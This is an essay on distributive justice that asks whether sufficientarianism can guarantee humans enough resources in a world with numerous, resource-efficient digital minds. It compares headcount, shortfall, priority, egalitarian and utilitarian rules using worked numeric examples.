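# Guaranteeing humans enough rather than an equal share in a world with digital minds

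## The problem of dividing resources between humans and digital minds

A digital mind is a computer-based system that is conscious or matters morally for its own sake on some other ground. Nobody has shown that one exists, but philosophers have begun to ask how humans should share resources with such minds. Digital minds could become very numerous and need very few resources to run, whereas the familiar rules for sharing developed among beings who all need roughly the same amount of food, shelter and care. If everyone received an equal share, a large enough population of digital minds could leave each human with too little to live on. If resources went wherever they do the most good, humans could end up with nothing. One alternative is to guarantee every human enough and let the digital minds do as well as they can with the rest. The obvious place to look for a justification is sufficientarianism,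 the view that what matters most in distribution is that everyone has enough, but this view raises the question of whether digital minds also have a claim to enough.

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. Hedonists say it consists of pleasure and freedom from pain, preference theorists say it consists of getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say it includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whose value does not depend wholly on how the person feels about them.

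Philosophers disagree about how far moral status depends on consciousness. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* reports Tom McClelland's view that consciousness alone is not enough. He argues that a self-driving car that experienced the road ahead would be remarkable, but ethically unimportant unless it had feelings about where it was going. He thinks moral status requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them, and he doubts that anyone will have a reliable test for it in the foreseeable future. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but they note that on some accounts an agent could have moral status without being conscious.

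The evidence is mostly against consciousness in existing AI systems. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combined expert ratings of 2024 language models across several rival theories of consciousness and found evidence against consciousness in those models, though not decisively. Only six of the experts answered every question about the language models. The problem of dividing resources between humans and digital minds therefore concerns future systems, but it could also arise by mistake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) says that people who wrongly treated large numbers of AI systems as moral patients, meaning beings with moral status, could divert essential resources from vulnerable humans and animals.

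### Why a digital mind might gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea descends from Robert Nozick's "utility monster" of 1974, an imaginary creature that gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise the sum of welfare, seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. He added that an enormous population could have the same effect, since there is no conceptual limit on a population's size.

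Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could gain this kind of advantage, so that their conclusion holds even if several fail. Some of the nine matter only under particular theories of welfare. Four of them are enough to show the problem.

Copying is the simplest way digital minds could come to have large claims on resources. Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. Copying does not change how efficiently each mind turns resources into wellbeing, but it adds minds that each have an ordinary claim, which increases the total.

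Digital minds would also probably be cheap to maintain. The price of computing has fallen enormously, virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and cars, and a digital mind need not get sick or grow old. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, which in a shortage is a powerful reason to favour the digital minds.

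Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with humanlike abilities could plausibly think thousands of times faster than a person and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. At first, running twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, so a subjective year still costs about the same, but one individual can use far more resources. A human with plenty of food gains little from more of it, whereas a digital mind can keep buying extra subjective life at a nearly constant price until it approaches the limits of the technology, where each further gain in speed costs more.

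Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the fourth route, a wider hedonic range, is more speculative. They argue that natural selection favored extreme pains more strongly than extreme pleasures, because an animal can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating affects its reproductive prospects as much per second. Engineers would not be under this pressure, so they might build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human torments, or more intense than anything a human brain can register.

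A super-beneficiary is easy to confuse with a super-patient, which is a being whose interests count for more than equally strong human interests because its moral status is higher. If a human and a digital mind have identical headaches and the digital mind's matters more, the digital mind is a super-patient. If the headaches matter equally but one painkiller could cure either a thousand digital headaches or one human headache, the digital minds are super-beneficiaries. Shelly Kagan has defended the view that moral status comes in degrees, so that a being could in principle have a higher status than humans. Others hold that humans have full moral status and that nothing can have more. Shulman and Bostrom mostly set this dispute aside, because a digital mind with only equal status already has an extreme claim on resources if it turns them into well-being very efficiently.

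### The basic-income argument

Shulman and Bostrom think that a simple utilitarian, faced with super-beneficiaries, ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish once humans are no longer useful. They also make the more unsettling claim that the ordinary principles of a welfare state may be enough to put humans in serious trouble, so even people who reject utilitarianism may face the problem.

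A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone out of taxes, has been proposed as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, its size depends on how many of them there are. With a budget B, H humans and N digital minds, each recipient gets B/(H + N). If a human needs h to survive, the payment is too small once H + N exceeds B/h. For example, a budget that could have paid every human ten times subsistence no longer covers it once digital minds outnumber humans by more than nine to one. A bigger budget can support more recipients, but the digital population can keep growing until it runs into some physical limit, and the payment sinks towards what a digital mind needs to survive.

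Digital minds would work and so enlarge the economy that pays the stipend, perhaps by a great deal. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people go on producing digital minds until the wage of the last one only covers its cost, wages fall towards the subsistence level for machines. Each worker on such a wage would add a claimant to the scheme but have almost no income to tax. A state could tax the owners of land and hardware, who might be very rich, but a population able to expand with every transfer can absorb whatever the state collects. The same fall in wages would leave humans unable to live on their earnings, so they would need the stipend most when it was shrinking.

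The state could instead ration by benefit, which would be worse for humans than equal payments. Shulman and Bostrom describe such a stipend as one on "an equal-benefits basis". Their illustration shows that they mean counting equal benefits equally, whoever receives them, and spending the money where it buys the most benefit. The state would then give a digital mind a year of life rather than give a human a day. The phrase could also suggest giving everybody the same benefit, but that would mean paying each human far more than each digital mind.

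Shulman and Bostrom think that to avoid both results, a society would have to favour humans over beings of at least equal status and greater need, restrict the copying of digital minds, or do some of each. Favouring humans invites comparison with older doctrines that justified oppressing other human groups. A limit on reproduction would infringe a basic liberty if a state imposed it on people as they are now, though Shulman and Bostrom suspect that humans who could produce a baby every few minutes would soon accept limits too.

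The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from moral status to a claim on the stipend. States pay benefits to their own residents and largely ignore poorer foreigners, who have moral status too. A state might treat digital minds the same way. Shulman and Bostrom anticipate this objection and answer that a digital mind working as an administrator or a personal assistant would be more a part of the community than a stranger on another continent. That seems right for some digital minds, but much less so for a billion copies that run in a data centre and have never dealt with a citizen.

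Another possibility, which they do not discuss at this point, is to pay each being what it needs, rather than paying everyone equally or according to how much they would benefit. If a digital mind needs a thousandth of what a human needs, the budget that ran short at nine digital minds per human would last until there were nine thousand. Unlimited copying would still eventually exhaust it, but this rule does not push humans below subsistence merely because other beings need less, and it does not rank anyone's interests above anyone else's.

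### How likely experts think such minds are

The fullest evidence on expert opinion comes from *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters; the other 4 claimed no specific expertise. In the survey, "digital mind" meant a computer that can have experiences of its own, and Caviola and Saad asked respondents to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

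The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will create one at some point. The median probability that someone would have created one was 4.5% by 2025 (the survey year), 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the medians were about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to support firm conclusions, but the gap is consistent with Caviola and Saad's warning that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

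For several questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created in or before 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion humans, roughly 120 times the present human population, within ten. A minority expected far slower growth, or none on that scale, so the average times are much longer than the medians.

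The same stipulation applied to the question on super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to estimate what share of all digital-mind welfare, ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, would belong to individuals whose capacity for welfare is more than 1,000 times that of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%. These figures are estimated shares of welfare, not probabilities that super-beneficiaries will exist. The gap between median and mean may reflect a point raised in the written comments, that even a few such beings could account for nearly all welfare, so the true share is likely to be close to either 0% or 100%.

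The definitions also differ. The survey question was about how much welfare one individual can have, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary by how much welfare it gets per unit of resources. A billion digital minds, each with an ordinary human capacity for welfare but needing a thousandth of the resources a human needs, would be super-beneficiaries by that definition and would add nothing to the share that respondents were estimating. One reason the sceptics gave was that developers would have little commercial motive to build colossal individual minds and might prefer many smaller, cheaper systems, which is close to the scenario behind the basic-income argument. The low median therefore counts against colossal individual minds arriving soon, but is very little evidence about large numbers of minds that each need few resources.

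Other surveys asked different people different questions, and their results differ. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a later survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, which was mainly about consciousness in infants but also asked respondents which groups contain some conscious members. Only 6% ticked current AI systems and 39% ticked future ones. There was no "don't know" option, so an unticked box could mean either doubt or denial. AI researchers, by contrast, gave long-run forecasts close to those that Caviola and Saad collected. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), their median credence in AI with subjective experience was 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) gives the sample as 582 researchers, alongside 838 members of the US public whose estimates for 2034 were similar. Down To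 Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* describes a separate poll of 1,202 Americans, in which 45% thought conscious AI impossible and 23% thought it possible.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether any of them is conscious. His figures are therefore better read as a forecast of how many systems might seem to have a claim to resources than of how many would have one.

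### A worked example

To compare rules for dividing resources, suppose a society has 1,000,000 units of some resource, such as money or energy, to divide among 100 humans and 100,000 digital minds. A human needs 1,000 units to have enough, and a digital mind needs 1.

| | Humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 100,000 |
| Units each needs to have enough | 1,000 | 1 |
| Units the whole group needs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
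| Welfare each gains per unit | 0.001 | 1 |

In the last row, having enough means a welfare level of 1 for both humans and digital minds. A digital mind's conversion rate is then a thousand times a human's. Giving everyone enough takes 200,000 units, a fifth of the total, so if any human falls short, the cause is the rule the society has chosen and not a shortage of resources.

In the model, welfare is also proportional to resources at every level for both groups, so doubling the units doubles the welfare. This simplification is false at both ends of the scale. A human with 10 units out of the 1,000 starves rather than enjoying a hundredth of a decent life, and a human with a million units is not a thousand times better off than one with a thousand. The assumption is more plausible for digital minds, since extra running speed brings nearly proportional gains at first. But those gains shrink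 near the technical limits, and some of the respondents to Caviola and Saad doubted that welfare keeps pace with computing power at all. The assumption therefore understates how bad tiny shares would be for humans and overstates how good huge shares would be for digital minds.

The populations are also fixed, which leaves out the copying that gives the basic-income argument much of its force. And the ratio of a thousand digital minds to each human is higher than Shiller expects by 2050, when he forecasts billions of digital minds, a number of the same order as the human population. Even the figure of 100,000 assumes there is a fact about how many digital minds exist. Shiller describes one model on one cluster of chips that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. That could be one mind or a hundred, and we would have to decide which before applying any rule that distributes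 resources per head.

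## What sufficientarianism claims

The classic statement of sufficientarianism is Harry Frankfurt's essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no particular moral importance and that what matters is that each person has enough. If everyone did, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". When he reissued the essay in his 2015 book *On Inequality*, he weakened the last claim slightly, calling inequality among people with enough money a matter "of no special or deliberate concern".

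Frankfurt thought comparisons between people direct attention to the wrong facts. A destitute person's life is bad because of what it lacks, and it would be no better if everyone else were destitute too. He accepted that inequality can cause harm, for example to democracy, but *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* points out that he traced this harm to some people having too little, not to the gap itself.

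"Enough" in Frankfurt's sense means more than survival. A person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than he has. He may still be unhappy, but he cannot reasonably blame his unhappiness on a lack of money. Frankfurt did not object to people having more than enough. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that the standard depends on a person's aims and circumstances, so it can differ from one person to the next.

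Frankfurt was writing about people and money, but we can easily apply his view to the society of 100 humans and 100,000 digital minds. Suppose each human gets 1,000 units and the digital minds split the other 900,000, getting nine each. Every human then has a welfare level of 1 and every digital mind a level of 9. An egalitarian would object to this gap, but on Frankfurt's view it is acceptable as long as 1,000 units are enough for a human.

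### The theses that define the view

Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) divided sufficientarianism into a positive and a negative thesis, and later writers have mostly kept her terms. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that once people have enough, further distributive requirements, such as equality or priority for the worse off, do not apply.

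Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, replaced the negative thesis with the weaker shift thesis, on which our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough but need not disappear. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, gives a schooling example that fits this idea. We might care about inequality below some level of education because education is good for the child who gets it, and above that level because parents who spend much more than others can undermine equality of opportunity. The negative thesis is then the extreme case, in which considerations of distributive justice no longer apply once people have enough.

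Neither the positive thesis nor the negative thesis alone makes someone a sufficientarian. A utilitarian also wants to lift people out of poverty, because a poor person usually gains more from a little money than a rich one does. Someone could accept the negative thesis and care nothing about the people who fall short. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, define sufficiency as the two theses together. Shields requires the positive thesis and the shift thesis, which allows views on which inequality among people who have enough still matters to some extent.

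Timmer thinks that these definitions hide what sufficientarians share with their rivals, and he replaces them with three claims about levels of a good. He calls them the continuum, priority and deficiency claims:

- At least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on one scale, for example "too little money" and "enough money".
- We have non-instrumental reasons to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others. A reason is non-instrumental if it does not rest on some further goal, such as reducing crime or increasing total welfare.
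- The lower a range is, the more priority benefits in it have.

Egalitarians and prioritarians reject the priority claim. A prioritarian gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but the weight falls smoothly, without a sharp change at any particular level. John Rawls accepted the priority claim but not the continuum claim. In his theory of justice, basic liberties come before equal opportunity, which comes before the distribution of resources, so the priority holds between different goods and not between lower and higher amounts of the same good. Someone who accepted the priority and continuum claims but put benefits *above* the threshold first would reject the deficiency claim, though Timmer cannot think of a reason anyone would do so.

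Timmer also argues that the positive thesis entails all three of his claims, but this doesn't seem to follow. A prioritarian can agree that escaping deprivation is especially important, because deprived people are very badly off, and still deny that the line itself has special significance. The entailment holds only if "especially important" means that a benefit below the line takes precedence because it is below the line.

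Timmer's definition covers many views that Axelsen and Nielsen's excludes. He counts Larry Temkin, a well-known egalitarian, as a modest sufficientarian, because Temkin thinks that great suffering may have an urgency that equality and priority do not explain. To the complaint that the word no longer separates rival theories, Timmer replies that people who accept a threshold disagree about the rest of justice, and that it helps to see where. He calls a rule that applies within one range a "range principle". A society could guarantee enough to all its members and then divide the rest equally, divide it to maximize total welfare, or leave it to the market, and Timmer would call each of these sufficientarian. Only leaving the rest to the market fits the negative thesis comfortably, and critics of that thesis say that it excuses unfair treatment of people who already have enough.

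### Comparing distributions when some people fall short

None of these theses settles how to compare two distributions in which somebody has too little. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, start from a yes-or-no test of whether everyone has enough. They think a failed test shows only that a society needs some remedy, which might follow other principles, and they read Frankfurt as separating the test from the remedy in the same way. Most sufficientarians want their view to guide the remedy too, and have proposed several rules for this. In the table, wᵢ is the welfare of person i, t is the threshold, and Σ is the sum over everyone.

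| Version | The better distribution is the one with |
|---|---|
| Headcount rule | more people for whom wᵢ ≥ t |
| Total shortfall | the smaller Σ max(0, t − wᵢ) |
| Weighted priority that stops at the threshold | the larger Σ g(min(wᵢ, t)), where g rises ever more slowly |
| Extra weight below the threshold | the larger Σ [k × min(wᵢ, t) + max(0, wᵢ − t)], where k is above 1 |

The headcount rule is the simplest sufficientarian rule, and many philosophers attribute it to Frankfurt. In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) proved that a ranking of distributions follows this rule if and only if it meets four conditions. They measure welfare on a scale from 0, the worst possible life, to 1, the best. Two of the conditions are standard in welfare economics: a change that helps some people and hurts nobody does not make things worse, and a comparison between two distributions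 does not depend on the welfare of people who are equally well off in both.

The other two conditions pull in opposite directions. One protects people from falling below a certain level. It says that having everybody exactly at that level is better than putting one person lower and all the others at some common level, however high. The other, which Alcantud and colleagues call absolute individual improvement, says that if one distribution is better than another, raising one person in it to the best possible life can never make it the worse of the two, even if her position in the other distribution improves as well. A utilitarian would reject this condition, because her last step up to the best possible life may be tiny while somebody else's loss is large.

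Their example shows how harsh the headcount rule can be. The threshold is 1/2, Alice has 5/8 and Bob has 0. If Alice transfers 1/4 to Bob, she has 3/8 and he has 1/4. She is still ahead of him and the total is unchanged, so most people who care at all about the worse off would welcome the transfer. But under the headcount rule the transfer makes things worse, because Alice no longer has enough and Bob still does not. Alcantud and colleagues do not defend the rule. They say anyone who finds one of the four conditions unacceptable should reject the rule.

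In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) reach the same rule without a welfare scale. They start from bundles of goods, such as food and clean water, and do not assume which bundles are enough. Their central condition, "sufficientarian judgment", applies when everyone starts with the same bundle. If changing Alice's bundle would make society worse off, no change to Bob's bundle can make up for any part of the loss.

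The proof starts by supposing that bundles can be good, middling or bad. If everyone has a middling bundle, replacing Alice's with a bad one makes society worse off. Giving Bob a good bundle must then be an improvement, because good is better than middling whatever Alice has. But sufficientarian judgment implies that it can't be an improvement, so there are at most two grades, enough and not enough. If it also makes no difference who gets which bundle, only the number of people who have enough matters.

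The headcount rule counts only how many people have enough, so it doesn't measure how far below the threshold the others are. Zameska (2020), in *The Sufficientarian Alternative*, compares two people who are each at −10 with two others at −100 and −1,000, on a scale where 10 is enough. The headcount rule treats the cases as equally good because nobody has enough in either, but the total shortfall is 40 in the first and 1,120 in the second. Basili and colleagues analyse a ranking by total shortfall and an alternative that compares the largest individual gap first, then the next largest, and so on.

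Minimising total shortfall still gives no extra weight to people further below the threshold. If the threshold is 10, one more unit of welfare for a person at 2 reduces the total by as much as one more unit for a person at 8. A sufficientarian who thinks the person at 2 has the stronger claim can use weighted priority instead, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare levels and counting any level above 10 as 10. Zameska attributes a view of this kind to Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks we have no moral obligation to increase happiness above the limit. We may do so, but not if it leaves people below the limit worse off.

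Rules that measure deprivation in different ways can share the property of absolute priority, which means that no gain above the threshold, however large, outweighs any gain below it. In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight describes standard sufficientarianism as the view that giving people enough, or as close to enough as possible, takes priority over every other distributive goal. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* builds a family of rankings on such a condition. Total shortfall and Tännsjö's capped weighting have the property because they give no weight to gains above the threshold. The headcount rule has it only in part, because someone who rises from far below the threshold to just below it does not change the count. The rule therefore ranks her gain no higher than a luxury for someone who already has plenty.

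If gains above the threshold count for nothing, a world in which everybody has barely enough is as good as one in which everybody flourishes. Zameska avoids this awkward result by comparing distributions in steps. The better distribution is the one with fewer people below the threshold. If the numbers are equal, it is the one with the smaller total shortfall. Welfare above the threshold decides only if the shortfalls are equal too. He defends giving absolute priority to getting people to the threshold as a way to stop many trivial benefits from together outweighing a decent life for one person.

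The last rule in the table does not give absolute priority to people below the threshold. It counts a unit of welfare below the threshold k times as much as a unit above it, so a large enough gain above the threshold can justify leaving somebody short. Timmer calls this non-lexical priority. These rules all compare distributions among a fixed population. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) deals with thresholds when the number of people can change.

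### Where the view parts from its neighbours

Suppose a society can choose one of four distributions of welfare among Alice, Bob and Carol, and that 10 units of welfare is enough for a person. To make prioritarianism concrete, let the value of a person's welfare be its square root, so each extra unit adds less value than the last.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Number with enough | Total shortfall | Lowest level | Sum of square roots |
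|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 7.3 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8.0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 7.1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14.0 |

A is best on both the headcount rule and Zameska's stepwise rule, though Alice is nearly destitute in it. B has the smallest total shortfall, though nobody in it has enough. B is also best on the capped version of weighted priority, because counting Carol's 100 as 10 lowers D's score from 14.0 to 7.2. Sufficientarians who agree about the threshold can therefore disagree about whether to choose a distribution in which two people out of three have enough or one in which nobody does.

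Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, favours C. So does the version of sufficientarianism that compares the largest shortfalls first, which resembles maximin as long as somebody has too little. They differ once everyone has enough. If the choice is between levels of 11, 50 and 50 and levels of 12, 12 and 12, maximin favours the second, even though Bob and Carol would lose 76 units between them. Nobody falls short in either case, so a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis has no reason of justice to prefer one to the other.

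Maximin has no threshold, but in a sense it treats every level of welfare as one. Alcantud and colleagues point out that it meets their condition about protecting whoever would fall below a threshold across a whole range of levels. Leximin is maximin with ties settled by looking at the next worst-off person, and so on. Chambers and Ye observe that if welfare could take only two values, 0 and 1, leximin would rank distributions exactly as the headcount rule does. The two rules differ because welfare has more than two levels.

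The prioritarian chooses D. Carol's gain from 9 to 100 adds 7 to the sum of square roots, while Bob's fall from 9 to 4 subtracts only 1. A weighting that favoured the worse off more strongly could change this choice, but no prioritarian weighting treats 10 as a threshold.

People who are not sufficientarians can also use a poverty line as a rule of thumb. A prioritarian welfare office might pay benefits to everyone below 10 because it cannot measure welfare precisely and knows that most of the people it should help are below that line. If its officials had the exact figures in the table, they would ignore the line and choose D. A sufficientarian would still use the line, because she thinks that being below it is itself a reason to help Alice and Bob first.

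The people in B have four more units of welfare below the threshold than the people in D, but Carol has 90 units above it in D. The rule that gives extra weight below the threshold therefore favours B over D only if k is above 22.5.

The same calculation is more worrying in the society with digital minds. Their conversion rate is a thousand times the human one, so the humans would get their 1,000 units each only if k were above 1,000. At any lower weight the digital minds would get everything, even though the society could easily provide enough for all. Under the rules that give no value to gains above the threshold, this cannot happen while there is enough for everyone, because the digital minds' surplus cannot outweigh a human shortfall. A guarantee for humans therefore depends heavily on how a sufficientarian treats gains above the threshold. A modest extra weight for people who fall short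 gives very little protection against a large enough difference in conversion rates.

### Enough of what?

All the formulas above assume that everybody's level can be measured on one scale. Basili and colleagues separate what people should have enough of from how much is enough. Frankfurt wrote about money, while later sufficientarians have mostly preferred welfare or capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. The choice makes a limited difference when everyone has similar needs, but it matters a great deal when some need far more resources than others to reach the same level of welfare or capability.

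Suppose first that "enough" means the same quantity of resources for every being. If the threshold is the 1,000 units a human needs, the society would need just over 100 million units to bring everyone up to it, and it has one million. That is enough for 1,000 beings, and under the headcount rule it would not matter whether any of them were human. If the threshold is instead the one unit a digital mind needs, everyone can reach it for 100,100 units, but the humans would count as having enough while they starved. A universal basic income has the same weakness.

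Chambers and Ye's theorem does not help here, because it applies only if everyone gets the same welfare from the same bundle and swapping two people's bundles makes no moral difference. The second condition is reasonable for two humans with similar needs, but exchanging a human's 1,000 units for a digital mind's one unit would kill the human. The obvious solution is to set a different threshold for each kind of being, as Frankfurt's account already allows. But then we need to explain why 1,000 units for a human and one unit for a digital mind are both enough, and the natural explanation is that they produce the same welfare or make the same kind of life possible. Resources would then only be a means to whatever justifies the thresholds.

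Measuring welfare directly gives the simple result in the worked example, where the society can provide enough for everyone. But welfare is private, whereas an outsider can observe money and, on some accounts, capabilities, and people disagree about whether digital minds would have any welfare. A common threshold also requires comparing the welfare of very different beings, which Alcantud and colleagues call a complex issue even for humans.

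Whether a being has enough can depend on how welfare is compared. Their scale sets 1 at the highest level of welfare that an individual can attain. Suppose a digital mind's best possible life contains a thousand times as much welfare as the best human life. If each being has its own scale from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 1/2, a digital mind with a hundred times the welfare of the happiest human would still fall short, and it could claim resources ahead of a human who was comfortably above the human threshold. If both were measured on a common scale against the human threshold, the digital mind would have far more than enough. A sufficientarian who says that everyone should reach a good level of welfare therefore also has to say whether "good" is relative to what a being could have achieved.

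Defining "enough" in terms of capabilities avoids part of this problem. Amartya Sen developed the idea of capabilities partly because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A wheelchair user, for example, may need more money than others to move around equally well. Martha Nussbaum argues that a decent political order must secure a threshold level of each of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, emotions, play and control over one's environment. She counts a shortfall in any one of them as a failure of justice, however much a person has of the others.

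Nussbaum's list describes human lives, and it is not clear how much of it would apply to a digital mind. Bodily health has no obvious counterpart in software, but control over one's environment might matter a great deal to a mind whose owner could delete it. Nussbaum also thinks the capabilities are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for trading one off against another. Timmer gives the example of two people who each lack a different capability. Both have priority over a third person who lacks neither, but the theory does not rank the two against each other. A human without adequate health care and a digital mind without any security against deletion would be in the same position. Nussbaum has suggested that a cost-benefit analysis may be necessary when capabilities conflict, although it would not fully capture what each side stands to lose.

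## What equality, priority and total welfare would give humans

A fifth of the million units would give everyone enough in the society of 100 humans and 100,000 digital minds. Egalitarians, utilitarians and prioritarians have other aims, and most of their divisions would leave the humans starving. In the table, a welfare level of 1 means having enough.

| Rule | Units per human | Units per digital mind | Welfare per human | Welfare per digital mind |
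|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 9.99 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 |
| Equal welfare | 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Priority for the worse off (square root) | 0.01 | 10 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Enough for everyone | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row leaves anything over, 800,000 units, and it assumes absolute priority for people below the threshold.

### Equal resources and equal welfare

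Egalitarians think it is bad or unjust in itself for some to have less than others, but they disagree about what people should have equal amounts of. Dividing resources equally would give everybody just under 10 units, which is nearly ten times what a digital mind needs but just under 1% of what a human needs.

Equal welfare reverses the result. Everyone can reach a welfare level of 5 if each human gets 5,000 units and each digital mind gets 5, so humans, who are 0.1% of the population, receive half of all resources. They receive so much because they are bad at turning resources into welfare, and they would receive more if they were worse at it. If a human needed 5,000 units to have enough instead of 1,000, each human would get about 8,300 units, humans together would get 83% of the total, and everyone's welfare would fall to 1.7.

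Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to this feature of equal welfare in "What Is Equality?" (1981). He imagined a man called Louis, living in a society that keeps everyone's welfare equal, who deliberately acquires an expensive taste, such as champagne. Louis is then less satisfied than other people with the same income, so the society has to take money from them to bring him up to their level. Dworkin thought this was unfair to the others.

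Humans have a stronger claim to compensation than Louis, because nobody chose to have a body that needs food and shelter. G. A. Cohen argued in reply to Dworkin that people should be compensated for expensive tastes they could not help having, and human needs would clearly meet that condition. Shulman and Bostrom appeal to a similar intuition when they compare humans to minorities that most people think it acceptable to protect despite the cost, such as the elderly, the disabled and the British Royal Family.

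Dworkin's objection has more force once a human has enough. Raising her from 1,000 units of resources to 5,000 adds 4 units of welfare, while the same 4,000 units of resources could give digital minds 4,000 units of welfare. She can already live decently and needs the extra resources only to keep up with beings whose luxuries take a thousandth of the resources hers do, which is close to Louis's position.

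Equal welfare also gives designers of digital minds a strange incentive. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build minds whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind would be fully satisfied with no resources, so an egalitarian about welfare would owe it nothing, and a company could build all its machines this way to keep their claims small. Some philosophers refuse to count unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. That may not help much, because virtual reality could also satisfy reasonable desires for friendship or knowledge with very few resources. A designer could equally create minds whose tastes take enormous resources to satisfy. These minds would not have chosen their tastes, so Cohen's test would entitle them to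 compensation.

### Levelling down

Equality never requires waste in the example, because the example sets no limit on how much humans can benefit from more resources. Suppose instead that human welfare cannot go above 2, a level each human reaches with 2,000 units. To keep everyone equal, the society must hold the digital minds at 2 as well, which leaves 600,000 units that nobody may use. Giving those units to the digital minds would raise their welfare to 8 without making any human worse off.

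This is the levelling-down objection, which Parfit (1991) pressed in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* If inequality is bad in itself, then wasting the 600,000 units makes the outcome better in one respect, though it benefits nobody. Most egalitarians also care about how well people's lives go, so they would judge the waste worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) replied that we should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even when its overall verdicts are sensible.

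Larry Temkin thinks egalitarians can resist the objection. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces its appeal to the assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Other ideals conflict with that assumption. For example, many people think it is bad if the wicked end up happier than the good, even when making the wicked less happy would benefit nobody. Temkin (2003) also argues that priority for the worse off cannot replace equality, because prioritarians do not care how people fare compared with others.

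Temkin's reply probably keeps the objection from refuting egalitarianism outright, but it is less persuasive here than in the cases egalitarians usually discuss. The humans in this case have lives as good as human lives can be, and nobody took anything from them to make the digital minds' lives better, so it is hard to say what is unfair about the gap. Egalitarians who object only to inequalities that someone wrongly caused could accept it, because a natural ceiling on human welfare is nobody's fault. Utilitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians all avoid the objection, since none of them thinks that wasting the units improves anything.

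### Total welfare and the utility monster

A utilitarian who maximizes total welfare would give the humans nothing, because moving one unit from a digital mind to a human lowers the total by 0.999. Giving every human enough would allow 100 humans to live decent lives, but would reduce the total by about a tenth, from 1,000,000 to 900,100.

Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* as an objection to utilitarianism, calling it unacceptable that we should "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Most readers have found the objection strong, though some utilitarians reply that our intuitions about such an alien creature are unreliable.

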